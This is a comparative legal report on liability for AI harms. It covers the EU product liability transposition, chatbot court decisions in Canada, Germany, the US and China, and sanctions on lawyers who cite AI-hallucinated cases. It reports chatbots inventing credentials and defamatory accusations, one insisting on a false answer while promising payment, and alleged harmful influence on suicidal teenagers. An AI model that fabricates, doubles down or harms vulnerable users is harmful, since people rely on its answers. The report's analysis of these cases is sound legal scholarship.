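EU member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and its rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service from that day. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into law, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve states had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

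Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that its parliament passed the act on 8 October and the government promulgated it on 27 October. In Austria, the consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, and no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) says that Sweden's parliament planned to vote on 25 November and that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline. The Dutch bill was still before the lower house in September, when the government answered members' questions on it in *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026). Reed Smith expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn.

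Legal family does not explain which states are late in transposing the directive. The four states known to have finished have civil law systems, but so do Greece, Portugal and Spain. Of the member states that Siems counts as common law, Cyprus had a draft, Ireland had begun work and Malta had not visibly started. Delay hurts claimants because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. A patient in a late state would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must read in line with the new directive as far as the old law's wording allows, or try to claim compensation from the state.

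The national texts already differ. Reed Smith and *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (Faegre Drinker, 2026) both report that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. Finland continues to exclude the development risk defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Denmark wants to retain its own rule that a distributor must prove it was not at fault. These choices follow earlier national law more closely than any legal family. Sweden and Finland may have gone further than the directive allows, and the Court of Justice might eventually have to decide whether they did.

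### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on the same day as the new product liability rules. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault, including that of a business using an AI system. If the hospital had ignored the supplier's warning about older scanners, for example, a court could have presumed that this fault led to the software's wrong result. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Product liability covers injury, property damage and loss of private data, so it does not help someone rejected for a job by a biased system. The directive could have covered such cases.

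The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, published that February, citing "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states. Critics thought the proposal was premature and overlapped with the new product liability rules. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it, objected that its withdrawal would benefit large technology companies. Each country's own tort law therefore still governs claims based on fault, and this is where legal families can differ most. In the Netherlands, *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid* (Dassen, 2026) called in November for a legal framework on liability for damage from AI models.

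### Have people used the rule?

The wording of strict product liability has spread much further than litigation under it, although the available counts are poor. A 2018 European Commission evaluation found at least 798 claims under the national versions of the 1985 directive between 2000 and 2016, or about 47 a year across the Union. The true number is certainly higher, because many claims settle privately and no central register exists. In the United States, people typically file tens of thousands of product liability suits a year in federal courts alone. Mass litigation inflates the American total, and a single dispute over military earplugs produced more than 200,000 claims. Japan has no comparable official series, but known suits under its product liability act appear to number in the hundreds over three decades.

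Some of the gap is only apparent. German claimants could often sue under ordinary tort law, where the 1968 decision already helped them, and those suits do not count as claims under the directive. Public health insurance also pays most medical bills in Europe and Japan, so injured people there have less need to sue.

Procedure probably explains much of the rest. An American lawyer can take a case for a share of the winnings, and a losing plaintiff does not usually pay the other side's lawyers, so the client risks little. Plaintiffs can obtain evidence from the manufacturer through discovery, and a jury may award large sums for pain or, in some cases, to punish the manufacturer. In Germany the loser pays both sides' costs according to a fixed scale, and lawyers can work for a share of the award only in limited circumstances. Japanese claimants pay court fees that rise with the amount they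 claim, and they have no civil jury.

England shares the American legal family but not these procedures. Parliament enacted the European rule in 1987. Losing parties in England generally pay the winner's costs, and juries do not hear such cases. English courts decided very few claims under the act in its first dozen years, which suggests that belonging to the common law is not enough to produce litigation on California's scale.

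The disclosure orders in the new directive may matter more than its definition of a product, because they bring a limited form of discovery to countries that had little of it. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents, according to Reed Smith. The directive does not introduce juries or change how claimants pay their lawyers, so a large rise in claims is not certain. The German bill described in A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* requires appellate courts to publish their final judgments in product liability cases online, to encourage consistent case law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) points out that those courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

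## Court decisions on harm done by chatbots

When a chatbot gives a false or harmful answer, the business that runs it can blame the company that built it, the builder can blame the person who typed the question, and both can argue that the software acted on its own. By mid-2026, courts in Canada, Germany, the United States and China had ruled on such arguments, mostly by applying law that predates chatbots. The table lists eight of their decisions. The Kiel decision concerns an automated database, but later German disputes about AI raise the same issue.

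| Decision | Legal basis | Role of fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Canada, February 2024 | Judge-made liability for careless statements | Airline had not taken reasonable care | Airline pays C$812 |
| Kiel Regional Court, Germany, February 2024 | Civil Code, company's reputation | Not needed for an injunction | Injunction |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia (US), May 2025 | Defamation | Claimant had to prove it and did not | Judgment for OpenAI |
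| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Florida (US), May 2025 | Strict product liability, negligence and other claims | Not needed for strict liability | Most claims proceed, then settlement |
| Hamburg Regional Court, Germany, September 2025 | Association's reputation | Not needed for an injunction | Preliminary injunction against xAI |
| Hangzhou Internet Court, China, January 2026 | Civil Code, general fault clause | User had to prove it and did not | Claim dismissed |
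| Higher Regional Court of Hamm, Germany, May 2026 | Unfair Competition Act | Not needed for an injunction | Injunction, appeal allowed |
| Munich Regional Court I, Germany, May 2026 | Civil Code, company's reputation | Not needed for an injunction | Preliminary injunction against Google |

### Chatbots on company websites

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt complained to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

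In effect, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called a "remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, which makes people liable for careless statements that others reasonably rely on. The House of Lords recognised this liability in 1963, and Canadian courts adopted it by citing that decision. Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough.

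A German court rejected a similar defence two years later. Two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. In April 2025, in reply to a simple question, its chatbot said that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were not, and the chatbot also gave them two more specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association demanded €260 in costs and a signed promise to pay a penalty if the claims reappeared. The company switched the chatbot off and had it reprogrammed to avoid the German word for "specialist", but refused to sign or pay.

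The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, that an outside firm had built it, and that its source texts contained nothing false about the doctors. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct, according to the judgment, which the association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, has published. The court relied on a 2021 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had attributed automatically generated contracts to the business behind the software. It also reasoned that the ease of fixing the chatbot proved that the company had control over it.

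The judges added that the company would have lost even if it had owed only a duty of care. A careful company would have expected people considering cosmetic surgery to ask about qualifications, foreseen that the chatbot might invent an answer and prevented this before putting it into service. As an alternative ground, this reasoning carries less weight than the main one. But it describes a duty that no legislator had written and that comes close to the one in the invented hospital case, to test an AI system before using it on the public. The court left open whether a company is also liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. The company may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) recorded the judgment as not final in June.

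DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend in which companies are in effect strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites. Strict liability describes the results better than the reasoning. The Canadian tribunal required carelessness, but readily inferred it. The German court ordered the company to stop and to pay €260 in costs, but a patient who wanted damages would normally have to prove fault.

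### False statements about other people

Chatbots can also harm people who have never used them. In the Kiel case, a business information website wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets, because the website's software had assigned another firm's notice to the company. The operator pointed out that no human had been involved, but the court held the operator directly responsible because it had chosen to publish through that software.

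The Hamburg court reached the same result for a chatbot. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted a false statement about the campaigning organisation Campact from its own account on X. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, xAI had to prove that the statement was true but did not try to. The court found that the use of AI made no legal difference and that users would, if anything, give the posts more credit because Grok described its statements as based on facts.

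Google had a better argument, because its AI Overviews summarise other people's websites. A Munich publishing house and its subsidiary found that Google's autocomplete suggested searching for the name of their online shop together with the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "yes", described dubious business practices and subscription traps, and linked the publishers to firms with which they had no connection. The main source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else.

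Earlier German case law favoured search engines. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible for offensive autocomplete suggestions, but only once Google knew of them. In 2018 it held that search engines need to act only after notice of an obvious violation, because nobody can check the whole web in advance and the internet is unusable without them. The judges in LG München I (2026) distinguished both decisions because an AI overview answers in its own words, and this one contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They reasoned that Google could compare the text with its sources and that people can search the web without overviews. A more lenient rule would also have left the publishers without anyone to sue, because no third party had made the false statements. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement and granted most of the injunction.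 It refused to ban the claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because that claim was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google.

An American court had reached the opposite result a year earlier. ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, while answering a journalist's question about a lawsuit. The journalist realised that it was false and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a state court gave judgment for the company. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors. It also found no negligence by OpenAI and no loss to Walters.

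The German judges gave such warnings much less weight. Google argued that users know they must check AI output. The Munich court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not excuse it, and that overviews would be of little use if readers had to check every link. The Hamm court thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. Legal family does not necessarily explain these differences, because the cases also differed in other ways. The journalist in Georgia had recognized the error, and Walters sought damages, while the German claimants sought injunctions.

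### A chatbot that promised to pay

The Chinese decision concerns a promise as well as a false statement. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received details of a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and recommended suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. City News Service reports that the user sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed, according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG.

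The court held that software has no legal capacity and cannot make a binding declaration, so the promise did not commit the company. Canadian and German judges reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that because a chatbot is not a person, its words must belong to the company that uses it. The facts explain part of the difference, since Moffatt bought a ticket because of what he read, while no sensible user would have relied on an offer of 100,000 yuan.

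The court considered the wrong address separately. It classed the chatbot as a service, which ruled out strict product liability, and applied the general fault rule in China's Civil Code. The user therefore had to prove both fault and harm, but proved neither. Providers must keep out illegal content and warn users clearly about the system's limits, but for ordinary accuracy they need only take reasonable technical measures, such as having the system look up documents before it answers. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* records the court's concern that strict liability could hinder innovation.

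China's private law is codified and owes much to the German model, yet the Chinese court was far more lenient towards the provider than the German courts were. This counts against any theory that the legal family decides the outcome, although a user who suffered no loss would probably have failed in Germany too if the claim had been for damages.

### Suicide cases in the United States

The most serious American claims concern physical harm. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using the Character.AI app in 2023 and became absorbed in conversations with its characters, including one based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google, arguing that the app was defective and that its makers had been negligent.

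The developer asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most claims continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her conclusion that the app is a product as far as the claims concern defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app". By this test, a missing age check would be a defect but a character's opinion would not. The Court of Justice of the European Union drew a similar distinction when it held that a newspaper's bad health advice was not a defective product. That distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the system's design generates the words.

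Strict liability was available because Florida's supreme court had adopted section 402A of the *Restatement* in 1976. This 1960s rule about products such as tools and bottles therefore applied to a chatbot without new legislation.

The developer also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the American free speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and compares the case with earlier suits against other media, which courts had rejected. The Munich judges accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression, but gave it little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and no person held it. Judges in both countries relied on their own constitutions and were reluctant to give a chatbot's output the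 full protection of human speech.

Parents have made similar claims against OpenAI. Adam Raine, who was 16, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. In August 2025 his parents filed what Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes as the first suit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family when he was in distress. OpenAI disputes the cause of his death. In its answer, quoted by the American think tank AEI, the company cites existing problems and more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines or people he trusted. This defence moves the argument from who is responsible for the chatbot to whether it caused the death, which is often the hardest thing to prove after a suicide.

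American courts do not yet seem to have produced a jury verdict or an appellate ruling on harm done by a chatbot. The nearest verdict is from March 2026, when a California jury awarded $3 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. *Jury holds Meta and Google liable* (Allyn, 2026) reports that the jury blamed Meta and Google for her depression and anxiety. Both companies have said they will appeal. Futurism notes that claimants are using the same argument, that the product is defective, against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. The verdict is an imperfect guide to those cases because a chatbot generates its own text, whereas social media companies mostly display what other people post. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

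### How a code clause becomes a duty

The Hangzhou decision is a clear example of a civil law judge making a rule. The code requires a person whose fault infringes another's rights and causes damage to compensate for it, but it does not define fault for chatbot providers. The court had to ask what a reasonable provider would have done, and it answered with a set of duties on warnings and technical safeguards. A common law judge in a negligence case asks nearly the same question. The Canadian tribunal drew its duty of care from earlier decisions and the Chinese court drew its own from an article of the code, but neither source mentions chatbots.

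The German code is less open. Its main clause on fault protects life, body, health, freedom, property and "another right". In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice used those last words to recognise a general right of personality, which now covers reputation and extends to companies. Judges also applied to this right, by analogy, a clause that lets owners stop interference with their property. That clause does not require fault, so the claimants in Munich did not have to show that Google had been careless. The Munich court described the right of personality as an open framework whose limits courts must work out case by case.

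The Munich judges explained why the 2013 and 2018 decisions did not fit AI Overviews, as common law judges do when they distinguish a precedent. The same court used the two code clauses against TikTok, which had argued that it did not know about a fake account because an AI tool had handled the complaint. The applicant obtained a preliminary injunction, according to the German law firm SKW Schwarz.

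The force of a ruling still differs, since only Canada and the United States, of the four countries, have binding precedent as a general rule. China's nearest equivalent is a series of guiding cases, mostly lower-court judgments, which the Supreme People's Court selects and expects other courts to consult. So far this difference has hardly mattered, because nearly all the chatbot decisions come from tribunals and trial courts whose rulings do not bind other courts in either family. If the Hamm case reaches the Federal Court of Justice, the first ruling with wide practical authority could well come from a civil law country.

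The decisions have not spread by citation either. The judges in Hamm and Munich cited no foreign court, even though the Canadian tribunal had already rejected the argument that a chatbot is a third party. The Hamm court relied on the Federal Court of Justice, an EU directive and German legal commentaries. This is consistent with Gelter and Siems's finding that European supreme courts seldom cite each other. Courts have agreed in rejecting the third-party argument mainly because it is weak under any legal system's ordinary rules. Law firms have been quicker than judges to compare the cases.

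### What settlements leave behind

Garcia's case ended without a trial. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle several other suits at the same time. They did not disclose the terms or admit liability in Garcia's case or in that of a 13-year-old in Colorado (The Nation, 2026).

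A settlement resolves a dispute only for the parties to it. No jury found that the app was defective or that it caused Setzer's death, and no appeal court reviewed the view that the app is a product. Conway's order can still persuade other judges, but it does not bind them, even in her own court. Florida's courts are also free to disagree with her reading of the state's liability law, because she is a federal judge. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman warned that such early victories might give claimants false hope.

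Settlements can also skew case law, because the cases that reach judgment may be the ones that defendants expected to win. A company that expects to lose has good reason to offer a settlement before a court issues a damaging judgment, and a grieving family has good reason to accept. OpenAI, for example, litigated to judgment against Walters, who had no provable loss.

Disputes in civil law countries can also end before a court rules. When a German consumer association sends a business a warning letter, the business usually signs the promise the letter demands, and the matter ends there. Aesthetify refused to sign, which led to the Hamm ruling.

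### Courts or legislatures first

S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang argued in a 2024 commentary for Project Syndicate that the common law system might handle generative AI better than the EU's legislation. Their main example was copyright. They thought the EU AI Act could impede a technology that needs human work as training data, while courts can weigh each dispute individually. They conceded that litigation is expensive and slow.

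Some of the chatbot cases support relying on courts and existing law. Judges answered a new question within about two years of the release of ChatGPT and did not need to define artificial intelligence first. They could also leave a point open, which is difficult in a statute. The Hamm court did this with leading questions. The Munich publishers relied on the Civil Code because the court found that the AI Act, so far as it applied at all, would only have let them complain to a regulator. The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive showed that legislation is not always faster.

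However, German and Chinese courts also reasoned case by case, so the advantage belongs to adjudication in general and not to the common law. Copyright is also a favourable example, because publishers and record companies know what they have lost and can afford to sue. Most people harmed by a chatbot are in a weaker position. Moffatt recovered C$812 after more than a year. If a chatbot's error cost a million customers $100 each and suing cost $500 each, no customer would have a reason to sue, even though they lost $100 million in total. Class actions can solve part of this problem. Germany solves another part with a statute that lets consumer associations sue, and the association in Hamm did not have to find any patient whom the chatbot had misled.

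Delay matters more for chatbots than for most products. Garcia's case lasted 15 months without reaching a trial, and in Hamm a first judgment on three short answers took 13 months. Developers kept releasing new models during both cases, while companies had little guidance on how much care a court would consider sufficient.

Courts are most limited in dealing with harm that nobody has yet suffered. A German court can forbid a company to make a false statement, but usually only if the company has already made it or is about to. No claimant can sue today over the possibility that a future model will help someone attack a power grid. The threat of damages may still make developers careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. A company with assets of $1 billion has no more to lose in court from a disaster costing $50 billion than from one costing $1 billion. Courts are therefore better suited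 to frequent, moderate harms, such as false statements about refunds or reputations, than to rare and very large ones. Only a rule that applies in advance can require precautions against those.

Legislatures can also correct a single point and leave the rest to judges. California did this in 2025 with AB 316, which stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper explains that defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others were partly at fault. The statute removes the defence that failed in British Columbia and Hamm, before any Californian appeal court has had to consider it.

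## The lawyer's duty to check AI output

Unlike the judges in the chatbot cases, judges deciding the narrower question of what a lawyer must do before giving a court AI-written text have cited each other across borders. Chatbots sometimes produce false statements that look genuine, called hallucinations, and these include court decisions that no court made. A judge who relied on such a decision could decide a case on law that does not exist. Courts in many countries have faced this problem within about three years, so their rulings are a good test of whether an AI duty spreads within a legal family.

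### From New York to London

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer suing the airline filed arguments that ChatGPT had generated. Neither the opposing lawyer nor the court could find seven of the cases cited. Judge Kevin Castel ordered the lawyer to produce them. The lawyer then asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases it had invented and filed the result, part of which Castel called "gibberish". In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) reports that Castel found both lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court.

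Castel applied existing rules, mainly Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. William Fry's *AI in Litigation* quotes his remark that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". The best-known ruling on the duty therefore applied a written rule, and as a trial court decision it binds no other court. English barristers learned of it from their regulator, the Bar Standards Board, which described the case in a blog post that October.

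The High Court of Justice in London considered this duty in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two lawsuits together. In one, a barrister acting for a man who needed emergency housing cited a nonexistent case, using a reference number that belonged to a dispute over a charity's business rates. In the other, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research, which included fake decisions, one of them attributed to the judge hearing the case.

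Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. They compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. They drew the duty from the codes of conduct for barristers and solicitors, which already required competent work and forbade misleading the court. Their main addition was that heads of chambers and managing partners must now take practical measures to ensure that their lawyers comply, and that the court may ask in later cases what measures they took.

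The judges listed seven possible responses to a breach:

- public criticism of the lawyer
- an order for costs
- a wasted costs order, which makes the lawyer pay for expense that the misconduct caused
- striking out the case
- referral to the lawyer's regulator
- proceedings for contempt of court
- referral to the police

The judges thought public criticism alone would rarely be enough. Contempt requires the lawyer to have known the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true, so carelessness is not contempt. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators.

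An appendix to the judgment collects cases from England and Wales, the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada, all of them from common law courts working in English. The judges used these cases to show how far the problem had spread and did not base the duty on them. Their account of *Mata* reads as if Castel had fined each lawyer $5,000, when he had imposed a single $5,000 penalty for which the lawyers and the firm were jointly liable, but the English reasoning did not depend on the amount.

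### Following a foreign ruling or mentioning it

Twenty-four days after *Ayinde*, a Johannesburg court decided *Northbound Processing v. SA Diamond Regulator* (2025), a dispute over a licence to refine precious metals. While drafting the judgment, Acting Judge Smit found that two cases cited in the winning side's written argument did not exist. The barrister responsible had used a subscription tool called Legal Genius, whose makers claimed it was "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation". Smit quoted long passages of *Ayinde* and held that its principles applied "with equal force in South Africa".

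Smit adapted the English text. The South African version leaves out the references to heads of chambers and managing partners, as well as a sentence in which the English judges called freely available tools incapable of reliable legal research. The second omission suits the facts, because Legal Genius was a paid product. Specialised tools can also be unreliable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in legal research systems that look up documents before answering.

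*Northbound* is still only a partial example of following *Ayinde*. Smit first endorsed *Mavundla*, a South African decision from January 2025 that had called reliance on AI for legal research "irresponsible and downright unprofessional", and then made the same order, a referral to the Legal Practice Council. Smit also relied on the South African code of judicial conduct, which obliges a judge with clear evidence of serious misconduct to report it. The result would probably have been the same without *Ayinde*. VDMA's *South African Courts Weigh In on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a South African magistrate had dealt with the problem on 29 June 2023, one week after *Mata*. The borrowing also concerned procedure, which mixed systems usually take from the common law.

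A court in Abu Dhabi went further and took the content of its rule from foreign rulings. The Abu Dhabi Global Market is a financial free zone that applies English common law inside a country with codified law. When a lawyer there cited false authorities, Justice Paul Heath reviewed *Ayinde* and the Canadian case *Ko v Li*, in which an Ontario judge had listed lawyers' duties. Outer Temple Chambers reports that the duties in Heath's decision include using technology competently, having a person review machine-written material and reading cases before citing them. The duties it reports match the Ontario list almost word for word. The court made a wasted costs order based on these duties.

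In *Guerin -v- O'Doherty* (2026), the Irish Court of Appeal set out its own principles on AI rather than adopting England's. The defendant in a defamation case had represented herself and filed invented authorities. Civil Litigation Brief's *Guidance for those using artificial intelligence to carry out legal research* (2026) reproduces the passage on AI, which cites no foreign case, although Irish judges often cite British judgments. Most of the principles nevertheless resemble those in *Ayinde*.

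An Irish court has said that anyone who uses AI for research in a case, with or without a lawyer, should tell the court and the other side. Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI* points out that this goes beyond the guidance of professional bodies and the rules in other jurisdictions. It is a clearer example of a judge-made duty than anything in *Mata*, because no existing code required it. The court did not penalise the defendant, because no guidance for people without lawyers existed when she wrote her submissions.

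In *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (2025), the Singapore High Court ordered a lawyer to pay S$800 personally for citing a fictitious case. The judgment cites seven Singapore cases and four foreign ones, according to an online summary, but counting citations does not show whether any of the four changed the reasoning. American courts mostly rely on each other's decisions. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 and relied on an earlier American decision for the law. The court's foreign source was a database by a Frenchman, which it used to show the scale of the problem.

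### Civil law courts

Civil law judges have dealt with invented citations under their own procedural and professional rules. In March 2025 a court in Florence declined to apply article 96 of the Italian code of civil procedure, which penalises people who litigate in bad faith or with gross negligence. Its reasons were that the invented rulings only reinforced a defence the party already had and that the other side had not proved any harm. In July 2025 a family court in Cologne reminded a lawyer that the federal statute on the legal profession forbids lawyers from knowingly spreading falsehoods.

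Neither court needed foreign rulings, because a domestic text already covered the conduct. The professional codes would also have been enough in London and Johannesburg, but common law judges cited foreign rulings anyway. Language is at least as good an explanation for this difference as legal family, as it was in Siems's study of European supreme courts, because the courts of Abu Dhabi's free zone also work in English.

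Legal family probably affects how much damage a fake case can do. Judges in continental systems must generally find the applicable rules themselves, under the maxim that the court knows the law. A court in Cologne can ignore a false reference and decide from the code. Common law judges depend more on the parties to bring them the relevant decisions, and a fake decision attributed to a higher court would bind them if it were real. A stricter duty on lawyers therefore makes sense in common law systems. This difference may explain the milder response in Florence, though two courts are too few to establish a pattern.

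Errors can also come from judges. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* describes a Quebec Superior Court decision whose reasons appear to contain fictitious citations. Nobody has established whether AI generated them.

### What the case counts measure

Damien Charlotin, the French lawyer whose work the Fifth Circuit used, maintains the main public database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations. He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, even some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. When the programmer Willison (2025) described the database in May 2025, it held 116 cases from 12 countries and already covered civil law countries, including Brazil, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain.

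By April 2026 the number of court cases involving AI hallucinations had passed 1,300, about 800 of them American, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026). On 12 October Vaquill found 2,184 cases, 1,492 (68 percent) of them from the United States. The latest total is 2,334 on 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

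Rates of fake citations differ greatly among common law countries, so these figures may not mean that the problem is specific to common law. Separate research in Canada found 249 cases, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 entries in October. There are about six recorded cases per million people in Canada, four in the United States and one and a half in the United Kingdom. The three counts use different definitions, so the ranking is rough.

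The United States has the most recorded cases partly because its court information is more accessible. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he told Robert that this accessibility makes his American coverage particularly strong. German courts publish only a small share of their decisions. Searches and referrals also work best in languages that Charlotin and his contacts read.

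The number of entries also depends on how many people go to court without a lawyer. People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, or 59 percent, and for 64 percent of Lee's British ones. Many of them cannot afford a lawyer and use a chatbot instead. In Germany, parties to civil cases in the regional courts and above must have a lawyer, which prevents many potential entries. This rule of civil procedure would produce a gap between Germany and the United States even if lawyers in both countries made the same number of mistakes.

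All the counts include a fake citation only if a judge spots it, mentions it and publishes the decision. A judge in an English or American court often explains a lawyer's mistake at length, while a French judgment is usually short and may not mention it. The database is therefore better at showing how courts respond to fake citations than at measuring how often people file them.

### Whether lawyers obey

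Judged by enforcement, the lawyer's duty to check AI output is the most firmly established AI duty so far. Courts in several countries have applied it to named parties hundreds of times, with real penalties. The largest sum in an American case involving a lawyer was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. In Ontario, a lawyer had to pay the professional regulator $31,150 in costs, the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

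Most cases end more mildly. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 among entries that listed a sum of money. Penalties seem to have become less common as cases multiplied. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 524 American cases in 2025, of which 97 led to monetary sanctions and 59 to disciplinary referrals. There were already 668 cases in 2026 by July, but only 58 monetary sanctions and 21 referrals. The share with a monetary sanction fell from 19 to 9 percent, though some of the drop may disappear as courts resolve recent cases.

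The warnings did not stop the problem for most of the period. Vaquill's count of American entries involving a lawyer rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026. In one of the more serious American cases, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). In England, the Guardian reported 17 months after *Ayinde* that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and that the judges had called her explanation "unsatisfactory" (quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, 2026).

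Charlotin's count fell from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He largely credits improved AI models and tools, which would mean that errors are becoming rarer even if lawyers check no more carefully. The decline may also partly reflect incomplete data, because he keeps adding older decisions. His total grew by 812 between late May and late November, but his quarterly figures imply only about 640 decisions from those months. The rest must be older, and the third-quarter count will probably grow in the same way.

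Better tools could make the remaining errors harder to catch. A judge can find in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real one to see that it does not support the argument. The appendix to *Ayinde* includes a British tax appeal in which the appellant had used AI and cited real cases that did not help him.

The number of cases doesn't show how often lawyers break the duty, because nobody knows how many use AI and check its work properly. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". The lawyers who get caught are also unrepresentative. A study of 114 American cases by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that they overwhelmingly involved lawyers practising alone or in small firms, who may have less money for research databases and no colleague to read a draft.

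The larger gap is people without lawyers, because no professional code covers them. The Irish court dealt with this by addressing its principles to every party. Chambers' *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* describes a British tribunal that considered *Ayinde* in a trade mark appeal and held that people representing themselves must not supply fabricated authorities either. Some American courts have instead turned the duty into a written rule. UNC Law Library mentions new state court rules that require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI in every case but decided against it.

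## The EU AI Act and the AI statutes of South Korea and Japan

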